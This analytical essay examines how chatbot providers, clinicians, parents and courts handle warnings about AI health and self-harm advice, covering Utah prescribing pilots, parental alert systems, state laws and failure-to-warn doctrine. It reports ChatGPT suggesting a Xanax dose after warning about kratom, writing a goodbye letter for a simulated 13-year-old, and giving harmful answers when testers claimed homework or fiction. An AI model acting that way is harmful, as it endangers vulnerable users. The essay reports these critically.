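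A notice telling the user to "ask your doctor" doesn't make the doctor an intermediary, because the company hasn't told the doctor anything and the doctor doesn't know that the conversation took place. The user has to relay the warning herself, even though she may not have understood which part of the answer was dangerous.

Etkin and Joralemon propose that clinicians add a short question to the forms or interview at the start of a visit: "have you used an AI chatbot for advice about your medications or symptoms?" The clinician would then evaluate the chatbot's advice independently and record why she accepted or rejected it. They base this duty on ordinary malpractice law, whose standard is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and suggest that failing to ask may come to look like a gap in care.

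They argue for a separate question because patients often don't volunteer such information. They cite an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, in which 29% had never had a patient disclose AI use. They also cite a meta-analysis showing that patients tell clinicians about herbal and similar complementary treatments only about a third of the time, often because nobody asks.

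Neither figure measures how often patients hide chatbot advice. A physician who has heard one patient mention ChatGPT in three years belongs to the other 71%, so the survey result is compatible with a very low rate of disclosure. The comparison with herbal treatments could be wrong in either direction, since some patients may be embarrassed to admit they consulted a machine, while others bring a printout of the conversation. Still, if patients often stay silent because clinicians don't ask, asking is an easy thing to try.

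### What the question can catch

US hospitals and clinics accredited by the Joint Commission already have to ask patients about everything they take, including supplements and over-the-counter drugs. If a chatbot persuaded someone to start taking St John's wort, that question should reveal the supplement. Etkin and Joralemon's question is more useful for things that don't appear on a list of medicines, such as a drug the patient is considering, a prescription she has stopped, or a diagnosis she has settled on.

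Suppose a man stops taking his blood pressure tablets because a chatbot said they were causing his cough. His records still list the tablets, and he may say "yes" when a nurse reads out the list, because he still has them at home. If he were asked about chatbots, he might explain what he did. The doctor could then change the prescription instead of wondering why his blood pressure has risen.

But clinicians can put the question only to people who see them, and only during a visit. In KFF's polling, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a provider. Suppose that clinicians asked all of these people and that 80% answered fully, which is an invented and probably generous figure. Clinicians would then hear about the chatbot's advice from about 46 of every 100 users. The other 54 would include many who used a chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment.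 Some of the 46 would also have acted on the advice before the visit, and a question at a check-up months later wouldn't protect a patient who had already combined Paxlovid with verapamil.

A clinician also can't tell from a "yes" whether the advice was harmful. Many patients would answer yes, mostly about harmless matters, and a busy clinic could soon treat the question as a formality. Asking "Has a chatbot led you to start, stop or change a medicine?" would produce fewer "yes" answers that need no action. It would miss self-diagnoses, so a clinic might also ask the broader question, but only when a patient comes in with a new symptom.

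The conversation that follows may also be difficult. Etkin and Joralemon argue that chatbot advice differs from advice on a medical website because it seems tailored to the patient, who can also question the chatbot's reasoning. They add that patients tend to resist correction of advice they found themselves. They cite no trial in which the intake question changed what patients did. The question is a sensible backup for patients who have a doctor, but it doesn't justify a chatbot company warning its users less.

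### Putting a professional back in the path

Another option is to have a professional approve the AI's advice before the patient can act on it. Utah is testing versions of this arrangement. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to use AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes how Nolla's app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. Patients with severe or complicated acne go to a human doctor.

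The AI in Utah's prescribing pilot can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The physician is an intermediary for every patient only in the first stage. In the second stage, a doctor who finds a mistake can tell the patient to stop using the cream. That may be enough for acne creams, because most of the harm they cause is mild and visible. With a drug that can cause a fatal heart rhythm on the third day, the doctor's instruction would often come too late. In the last stage, doctors never see most patients' cases. The weekly sample can reveal a fault that affects many people, but it protects an individual patient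 only if her prescription is in the sample.

The early stages are better at catching common errors than rare ones. If 3% of the AI's prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no serious errors in the first 100. There would be the same chance of finding none in the first 500 if the rate were about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be alarming for blood thinners. These calculations assume that the reviewing physician notices every error, which the experiments on clinicians make doubtful.

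Utah's older pilot, with the company Doctronic, gives some idea of how such reviews go. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has processed renewals of existing prescriptions, excluding controlled substances. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

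Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician looked at the disagreements, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget. State officials had earlier said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that they knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

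These results are encouraging, but agreement between the physicians and the AI is limited evidence of safety. The sample was small, and the physicians reported the data themselves. They also judged the AI's recommendations using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a medicine from another clinic and the AI didn't find it, the physician and the AI could agree on a dangerous renewal.

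A doctor's name on a prescription can also suggest more oversight than there is. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber in later phases, when the AI decides on its own. The company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for any problems. This should help injured patients get compensation, but it does not mean a physician considered the risk beforehand. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgment, not just a human in the loop. Xu would likewise assign liability by how much review a system actually gets, whatever its official label.

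The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which sets up the 12-month acne pilot, bars Nolla from using its user terms to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. The company can still warn patients about side effects, but it can't rely on a common disclaimer like "use at your own risk" to avoid paying for a bad prescription. That gives it a financial reason to find out whether its warnings and reviews work.

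### A pharmacist's duty for chatbots

Doctors will never see most chatbot conversations, which raises the question of whether the chatbot itself should have a duty to warn like a pharmacist's. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty to warn when a pharmacy already has information showing that a drug is dangerous for a particular patient. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and similar painkillers, and the pharmacy's computer had a record of the allergy. When she brought in a prescription for one of these drugs, the computer produced an alert, but the pharmacist overrode it without telling her or her doctor, and she had an allergic reaction. The court considered the burden of warning minimal, since a phone call to the doctor or a word to the patient would have been enough.

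The same rule would be easy to apply to some chatbot conversations. If a woman writes that she takes verapamil and later asks whether she can take Paxlovid, the chatbot has both facts it needs. Its provider would have a duty to make sure the chatbot named the interaction and told her to speak to a pharmacist before taking the two together. The warning would be specific, appear beside the dangerous answer, and not depend on her having a doctor.

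Other pharmacy cases suggest further duties. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that pharmacists must stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs when a customer uses them up unreasonably fast. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could detect a similar pattern. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a pharmacy's liability for leaving a serious side effect off its short list of a drug's side effects, because customers could reasonably take such a list to be complete.

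An incomplete or contradictory warning from a chatbot can be just as misleading. In May 2025 Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether Xanax would relieve his nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous, but then suggested a dose of Xanax in case his symptoms were intense. A pharmacist who gave the same warning and then handed over the tablets would not have done her job. Nelson died hours later with kratom, Xanax and alcohol in his body, and his parents have sued OpenAI.

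Pharmacists' duties vary by place, however. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Alabama's Supreme Court has held that pharmacists have no general duty to warn customers about hazardous side effects, though it allowed an exception. The court relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, which leaves warning the patient to the prescriber. A chatbot user may have no prescriber, which weakens the Alabama rule as an argument against a duty to warn for chatbots.

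The practical differences are harder to overcome. A pharmacist usually has a prescription and a record of earlier ones, whereas a chatbot may have only what the user has typed. If the woman never mentions verapamil, a duty based on what she said doesn't cover it, and she may take the lack of a warning to mean that Paxlovid is safe for her. The chatbot would have to ask what else she takes before answering. Even then, she might forget a medicine or mention her husband's tablets in a way that makes them seem like hers.

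A duty based on what the provider knows could also encourage companies to switch off memory between conversations, so that nobody could blame them for forgetting an allergy the user mentioned months earlier. Requiring them to remember would mean storing sensitive health information for months, and people who use chatbots for privacy might then disclose less. A reasonable compromise would be for the duty to cover everything in the current conversation, plus anything the user has chosen to save, such as a list of medicines and allergies.

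Companies that fear lawsuits might also warn about every possible interaction. Patients would probably learn to ignore these warnings, as doctors do with drug interaction alerts. If companies had to warn only about serious, well-established dangers, patients would see fewer warnings and find them easier to take seriously. A chatbot that refused to discuss medicines would avoid some bad answers, but it couldn't stop someone from taking a drug they already have, and that person may ask elsewhere.

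To catch drug interactions that the model misses, a provider could have separate software check a database, as pharmacies do, whenever a user names two medicines. If the software found a serious interaction, it could insert the warning itself and offer to connect the user with a pharmacist. The user could then consult a pharmacist before taking the medicines, if the provider had arranged for one to answer.

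## When parents should be warned

When a 15-year-old tells a chatbot they want to die, usually no doctor or pharmacist is following the conversation, but a parent may be in the next room. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots.

Companies and governments give parents three different things. The first is general information about risks, such as the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a web page that explains why children use companion chatbots and what can go wrong. This helps only if parents remember it when trouble starts. The second is a set of controls that change what the chatbot does for their child, such as hours when it won't work. These keep working after parents spend an evening setting them up. The third is an alert that their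 own child may be in danger now. It requires a frightened parent to do the right thing at once, with very little information.

### From the conversation to the parent's phone

OpenAI introduced its alerts in September 2025, and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how they work now. The parent and teenager first have to link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other must accept it, and a teenager can link to only one parent. Alerts are on by default, though they may take a few hours to start working. In August 2026 the company launched a teen version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* states that users enter it automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if the software estimates that they are under 18. Teenagers can use this version without linking to a parent, but then no parent receives alerts.

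Once a parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, software looks for messages that suggest serious self-harm. *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of OpenAI's instructions, describes a small team of trained reviewers who then judge whether the teenager shows signs of acute distress. If they think so, the parent gets an email, text message or phone notification. Reviewers now also look for signs of disordered eating, but only in ordinary chats. OpenAI also notifies parents if it permanently closes a linked account over violence, possibly after a different kind of review.

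The alert names the type of concern and may list sources of support. It contains nothing from the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript. So a father may learn that his daughter's messages raised a concern about self-harm, but not that she mentioned the pills in the bathroom cabinet. OpenAI advises parents to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgment, and help the teenager contact a trusted person, a professional or a crisis line. If someone may be in immediate danger, parents should call emergency services.

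Character.AI's Parental Insights tool does much less. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes it as a weekly email. The email lists the teenager's total time on the platform and their top characters, according to ConductAtlas' *Parental Insights Weekly Activity Report*, a record of the company's safety page. Before Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, a mother could have learned from the email that her son had spent nine hours with one character, but not that he had talked about dying.

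The teenager also has to switch the tool on by entering a parent's email address, according to ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Access Activation*. When Futurism tested it, Character.AI emailed the parent after the "teenager" turned the tool off, but sent no immediate notice when the same person signed in with a new account. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so the tool's future is uncertain.

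According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, parents who supervise a teenager's account can see up to ten topics the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week. This is more detail than a list of hours spent and characters used, but less than a transcript. In July 2026, Meta said it would also alert parents to signs of suicide risk, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

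### Whether the alerts arrive

Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes an October 2026 test of ChatGPT's alerts by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group. The group used four pairs of parent and teen accounts, one pair each in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. It registered every teen account as a 13-year-old's, left the linked accounts alone for at least a day, and then asked each account the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse.

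The British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents got none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. None of the four got an alert about eating disorders.

The Youth AI Safety Institute got a worse result when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts. None of these conversations triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics did, so the institute suspects that alerts depend on a teenager's history rather than on how serious a message is.

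OpenAI replied that most of the institute's tests may have ended before the alerts became active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts long enough, and that none of the test accounts produced a timely alert.

The British and Irish results suggest that an account doesn't need weeks of history to trigger an alert, which gives OpenAI's explanation some support. But the American and Canadian accounts had the same waiting period and questions. Four pairs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and outsiders can't tell whether the software missed the messages or a reviewer decided they weren't serious.

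In its own summary, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the center is harsher, stating that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That may be fair as a count of conversations, but half of the parents received at least one alert. The number of parents alerted matters more, because a single alert can be enough to prompt a parent to talk with their child.

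Even a reliable alert about self-harm wouldn't show parents that the chatbot had given bad advice and made the danger worse, because the system checks what the teenager writes. The center's researchers judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful (41%). When they kept pressing for up to 20 minutes after each safe answer, often by saying the question was for homework or fiction, the total rose to 98. They chose difficult questions, so these figures don't show how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers.

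### How parents differ from doctors

Parents can meet some of the conditions for a good intermediary better than doctors do. A mother usually knows that her son has stopped eating with the family or has just lost a friend, and she already feels responsible for him. If she is awake and at home when the alert comes, she can sit with him, lock up the medicines or drive him to hospital within minutes.

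But parents have much less control over access than a doctor who prescribes a drug. ChatGPT's quiet hours block only the linked account, and a teenager can unlink it at any time, although OpenAI then notifies the parent. Internet Matters' *ChatGPT parental controls* points out that children can also avoid the controls by using ChatGPT without logging in. ChatGPT is supposed to switch users who lie about their age to the teen version. Yet it did not switch the institute's adult-registered test accounts over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

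Most parents also have no training in judging suicide risk. A doctor who reads a drug warning can consult the evidence and colleagues, but a parent who gets a one-line alert may panic and confiscate the phone, or dismiss the problem as teenage drama. It would help if the alert included clear instructions, such as to ask the child directly about suicide and to put medicines and weapons out of reach.

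Finally, parents may not know that their child has a chatbot account, whereas doctors know which drugs they have prescribed. Alerts also can't help families who haven't linked their accounts, and experience with social media suggests that few will. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the country, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Comparable figures for chatbots are hard to find.

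### How many alerts would be true

OpenAI introduced the alerts in *家長控制簡介* (2025), where it says it may sometimes alarm parents when there is no real danger, but considers this better than staying silent. As with crisis banners, most alerts can be false when real danger is rare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 1 in 500 is at acute risk. Software detects 90% of the teenagers at risk and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Human reviewers then dismiss 90% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the true ones.

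| | Software alone | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| At acute risk, parent alerted | 180 | 162 |
| At acute risk, no alert | 20 | 38 |
| Not at acute risk, parent alerted | 1,996 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 45% |

Human review would raise the share of alerts that are true from 8% to 45%, but it would almost double the number of teenagers at risk whose parents are not alerted. If 10% of families linked their accounts, and teenagers at risk were as likely as others to have linked accounts, the system with human review would alert the parents of 81 of every 1,000 teenagers at acute risk. Persuading more families to link accounts could therefore protect more teenagers than improving the software.

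School monitoring gives a rough idea of how accurate alerts are in practice. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on Lawrence, Kansas, where the company Gaggle scans students' school accounts for signs of danger. School officials judged almost two-thirds of nearly 1,200 flagged incidents to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms set off by homework. Gaggle also looks for dangers other than suicide, so the figure isn't a direct estimate for ChatGPT's alerts.

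A false alarm can still help, since a miserable teenager who is in no acute danger may be glad that somebody asked. But if a boy is researching an essay about suicide and his parents search his bedroom after a warning, he may decide never to ask a chatbot about the subject again.

Getting no alert can also mislead parents. The institute worries that ChatGPT's teen version gives parents false confidence, and a mother who has heard nothing from OpenAI may dismiss her worries about her son. Parents should trust what they see at home over the lack of an alert.

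### What supervision does to teenagers

Teenagers may confide less if a parent could find out. Pennsylvania's guidance for parents notes that some children ask AI about things they are uncomfortable raising with their family. The best evidence comes from medicine. Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 adolescents. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 67% were willing to seek care in future, compared with 53% of those who heard no mention of it.

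In Ford and colleagues' experiment, some adolescents were promised confidentiality with exceptions, much as a chatbot might keep conversations private except in an emergency. Of these, 62% were willing to return, compared with 72% of those given an unconditional promise. The exceptions seem to have deterred some adolescents, but more were willing to return after a limited promise than after no promise. The adolescents were imagining a doctor, and they reported only what they would do. Still, the result is a good reason for a chatbot company to tell teenagers exactly when the company will contact a parent.

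Supervision could also leave parents knowing less. Stattin and Kerr (2000) studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and found that parents knew about their children's lives mainly because the children chose to tell them, and less because of supervision. If an alert damages a child's trust, the child could therefore stop telling their parents much of what they would otherwise have shared.

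Teenagers' comments on monitoring apps are mostly hostile. Ghosh and colleagues (2018) analysed 736 app store reviews by children and teenagers, of which 76% gave the lowest possible rating, although annoyed users are probably more likely to write reviews. In a separate survey of 215 parents and their teenagers, they linked greater parental control to more online risks. This gives no support to the idea that these tools keep teenagers safe, though it doesn't show that control causes harm either, because parents may install such apps after something has gone wrong.

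Teenagers might want to keep their conversations private from others besides their parents. Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chats. The deal depends on a court allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again.

An alert to a parent could endanger a child whose home is unsafe. If a boy tells ChatGPT that his father hits him, the parent linked to his account may be that father. OpenAI wouldn't pass on what the boy wrote, but even an alert without details could lead his father to interrogate him. The boy could refuse to link the accounts, unless his father makes him accept. OpenAI knows about his home only from what he types, so it can't reliably tell when an alert would put him in danger.

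Another objection is that parental tools shift responsibility from companies to families. Lecher reported that when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a set of child safety laws, he said "parents can't compete" with technology companies' engineering and algorithms.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, would rely more on parents. In ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that parental controls suit families better than bans or uniform content rules because families' values and children's needs differ. Ambrose also opposes universal age checks, legal time limits and reliance on warning labels. Ambrose calls the federal CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. The bill, introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and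 switch off rewards and push notifications.

Ambrose's argument is persuasive where reasonable families disagree, such as over whether a 16-year-old may create images or chat for 90 minutes. It is much weaker for hazards that hardly any parent would accept. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old in the center's test. No family should have to find a setting to prevent that. Ambrose does want policymakers to address conversations about suicide separately. The paper also proposes a signal that parents could set once on a child's device to tell every app that the user is underage, which would help parents who don't know which chatbots their children use.

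### Laws that rely on parents and laws that change the chatbot

State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California and New York have passed two of the most important bills, which treat parents very differently.

California's SB 1119 requires companion chatbots to have protective default settings for children from July 2027, according to the enacted text on the CalMatters website. These settings turn off push notifications, restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent who has linked an account can change them, so they stay on if no parent does. Parents can also block children under 16 from using the chatbot.

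Time limits like these would affect only a minority of teenagers on ChatGPT. OpenAI says teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026).

SB 1119 lets an operator choose whether to alert a parent when it determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The operator must notify a linked parent, give the child a quick, direct connection to the 988 crisis line or a similar service, or do both. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so. It can't choose notification if this risks serious harm to the child.

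Lecher wrote that the law will require companies to alert parents, but a company can comply by offering only the crisis line. That flexibility helps a child in an unsafe home, but it also lets a company avoid building an alert system. The duty to notify a parent, where practicable, becomes firmer once an operator knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, which is too late for a warning to prevent that harm.

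The law also requires operators to tell children with linked accounts, in language suited to their age, that a parent may be notified. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that telling them is wise. Children must also get usage reminders and periodic notices that the chatbot is AI, though no longer at fixed three-hour intervals. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended their chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. Without figures for similar teenagers who got no reminder, we can't know how many would have stopped anyway.

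SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, using excessive flattery or helping a child hide their chatbot use from parents. The chatbot also mustn't discourage a child from taking a health or safety concern to a professional or a suitable adult. By 2028, operators must run tests with children and parents to check whether they can find and use the safety features.

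New York's S9051B regulates chatbot operators and doesn't rely on parents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act bars operators from offering "unsafe AI companion features" unless they have used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor (New York State Senate, 2026, *An act to amend the general business law*). These features include flattery, claims to feel human emotions, sexually explicit content, the promotion of suicide, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

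S9051B covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. It makes no exception for parental permission, so a child with neglectful or violent parents should get the same protection as any other. But families can't opt out of restrictions they consider excessive, and adults may have to prove their age. The law also doesn't define flattery, and Popular AI asks whether "That's a smart question" would count.

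One of New York's restrictions could make chatbots less safe. A chatbot talking with a minor may not use information about the user's health or well-being from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. Read literally, this could stop ChatGPT from using its safety summaries to respond more carefully to a minor who mentioned suicide the day before. It could also stop a chatbot from remembering a teenager's penicillin allergy. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety from its memory restrictions. New York's attorney general could try to clarify the point in rules issued under the law, but an explicit exception in the statute would be safer.

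### Contacts chosen by adults

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets adults (18 or over, or 19 or over in South Korea) name one person the company can notify if ChatGPT identifies a serious concern about suicide.

This arrangement avoids some of the problems with warning parents. A woman with a violent husband can name her sister, and by doing so agrees in advance that OpenAI may contact her sister. But she has to set it up before she needs it, and the loneliest users may have nobody to name. The sister may also live hours away and have no more training than a parent.

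Parents stop receiving alerts about a teenager when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. The Trusted Contact feature doesn't automatically replace those alerts, so OpenAI may have nobody to notify about a student who has just left home.

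## What the law asks of a warning

People who are harmed after following a chatbot's advice can sue the company for failing to warn them, and so can parents whose children are harmed. In the United States this is a standard product liability claim. The jury has to answer some of the same questions as researchers who study warnings, such as whether the message was clear and whether a better one would have changed what the person did. A company can also lose despite a good warning if it could reasonably have made the product safer.

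### What an injured person has to prove

States word failure-to-warn claims differently, but the claims have three main parts: a foreseeable risk, an inadequate warning, and an injury that an adequate warning would have prevented. In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, the standard jury instructions also require that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk for themselves.

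Foreseeability is usually the easiest part for claimants to prove, because AI companies publish research on their models' faults. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that Scott Winters, the pastor who sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice, relies on the company's own safety report for GPT-4o, which listed "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" as unresolved risks before his injury. Accuracy notices also help claimants, since a company that tells every user its chatbot makes mistakes can hardly deny knowing it.

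The same notice helps the company argue that the risk was obvious. In Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), lawyers writing for the defence side expect companies to make this argument, particularly where the chatbot said it was not giving medical advice. The argument is reasonable when a chatbot gets a date wrong in a school essay, but much weaker for the patient taking verapamil, who may know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that this answer could make her collapse.

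The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* directs courts to consider a warning's content, clarity and forcefulness, and who is likely to use the product, but it gives no formula for adequacy. In *MacDonald v. Ortho*, the Massachusetts birth control case, the maker had told users that the pills could cause fatal blood clots, including in the brain, but had not used the word "stroke". The court held that a jury could find this warning inadequate even though it complied with FDA rules. By that standard, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a poor warning about drug interactions.

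Courts also recognise that a label can include too much. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a worker burned by propane argued that the label should have described the danger in more detail. A federal appeals court ruled against him, partly because each added item weakens the others.

A company can undermine its own warning by contradicting it. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find that heavy promotion of an antibiotic had cancelled out the maker's warning about a fatal blood disorder. The parents of Sam Nelson, the student who died after asking ChatGPT about kratom and Xanax, accuse OpenAI of failing to warn about lethal combinations, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). They could similarly argue that ChatGPT undermined its warning by suggesting a dose afterward.

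Arnold & Porter advise AI companies to consider giving warnings at moments of heightened risk, reinforcing them in long sessions, and adapting them for minors and parents. Research on product warnings supports most of this advice. The exception is repetition, which may look good to a jury but lead users to ignore the message.

Causation is often the hardest part of a failure-to-warn claim to prove. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explains that under Florida law, such a claim fails if the person didn't read the product's warning label or already knew the risks. Some courts make an exception when the person argues that the warning was too easy to miss. In *Rhodes v. Interstate Battery* (1984), a car battery exploded when a man lit a match near it. A federal appeals court let him sue even though he hadn't read the battery's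 warnings, because he argued that the maker hadn't done enough to draw attention to them. Chatbot users who never read the disclaimer at the bottom of the chat window would need a similar argument.

### The heeding presumption

An injured person who sues over a missing warning has to show what she would have done if there had been one. She can testify that she would have followed it, but almost anyone in her position would say the same. Some states, including Texas and New Jersey, therefore presume that she would have followed an adequate warning unless the company produces evidence that she wouldn't have. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption. California's courts have not adopted it as a general rule, and in *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001) a federal court applying California law refused to use it.

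The presumption that people would have heeded an adequate warning is wrong about how they respond to many warnings. When Internet Explorer interrupted people to warn them about phishing, 45% still fell for it. Medical students switched to ChatGPT's suggested diagnosis about as often with the accuracy notice as without it. Good warnings can do much better. Firefox users turned back from more than nine in ten of its malware warnings. A court that presumes people would have heeded a full-page alert about one dangerous answer may be right in most cases, but the same presumption about a line of small print would be mostly false.

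In *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), an asbestos case, New Jersey's Supreme Court based the presumption on policy rather than on proof that people heed warnings. The court reasoned that the presumption encourages companies to warn and spares juries from speculating about what a worker would have done decades earlier.

Suppose 100 people act on the same dangerous answer and all are injured, and that a good warning would have stopped 30 of them. If nobody has evidence about which 30, the warning would have had a 30% chance of saving each person. Civil cases usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so all 100 lose and the company pays nothing for the 30 injuries it could have prevented. With the presumption, all 100 can win, and the company also pays for the 70 injuries that a warning would not have prevented.

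Evidence about the individual can improve on both results, and chatbot companies often have more of it than solvent makers do. A man who asked ChatGPT three times whether he should go to hospital would probably have gone if it had told him to. But if he had dismissed the same warning in ten earlier conversations, the company would have a good case that an eleventh warning would have made no difference.

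To defeat causation with this defence, the company has to argue that users like this one ignore warnings. If they do, its own notices were never likely to protect them, and the claimant can ask why the company relied on notices at all.

### When the product could have been safer

An influential comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) let sellers assume that people would read and heed their warnings, so a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning was not defective. The *Restatement (Third)* rejects that approach. If a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it should do so instead of giving a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The newer comment gives reasons that warning researchers would recognise: a warning may not reach users, and they may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it.

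The Texas Supreme Court followed the newer rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against exactly this mistake and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The mechanic still won, because the jury had evidence that a different design of the tyre's inner edge would have prevented the explosion.

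The rule matters for chatbots because many of their risks could be addressed by means other than a warning. A company can check drug combinations against a database, or stop a character from claiming to have a medical licence. Arnold & Porter note that claimants already propose alternatives such as firm refusals on self-harm and automatically ending the conversation in a crisis. They expect these claims to depend on evidence that the alternatives were feasible.

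A remedy also has to be reasonable. A database check is easier to defend than a refusal to answer any medical question, because it doesn't block good answers. California law favours the injured person on this point. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once claimants show that a product's design caused their injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule helps claimants only if the chatbot is a product, and according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, California courts are still deciding whether product liability extends to the features of social media platforms.

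### How disclaimers have fared in court

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT's disclaimers helped the company win. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), she found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information.

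The warnings mattered because a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit, had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before, and found out within an hour and a half that the summary was false. OpenAI would have won even without this point, because Walters had not shown the degree of fault that defamation law requires and had no recoverable damages.

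*Walters* is therefore weak support for a company that has injured someone. The only reader was an experienced user who doubted the answer and checked it. The notice is meant to make users do this, but most users in the experiments did not. Unlike that reader, a patient who believes a wrong answer about Paxlovid and takes the pills has relied on the answer.

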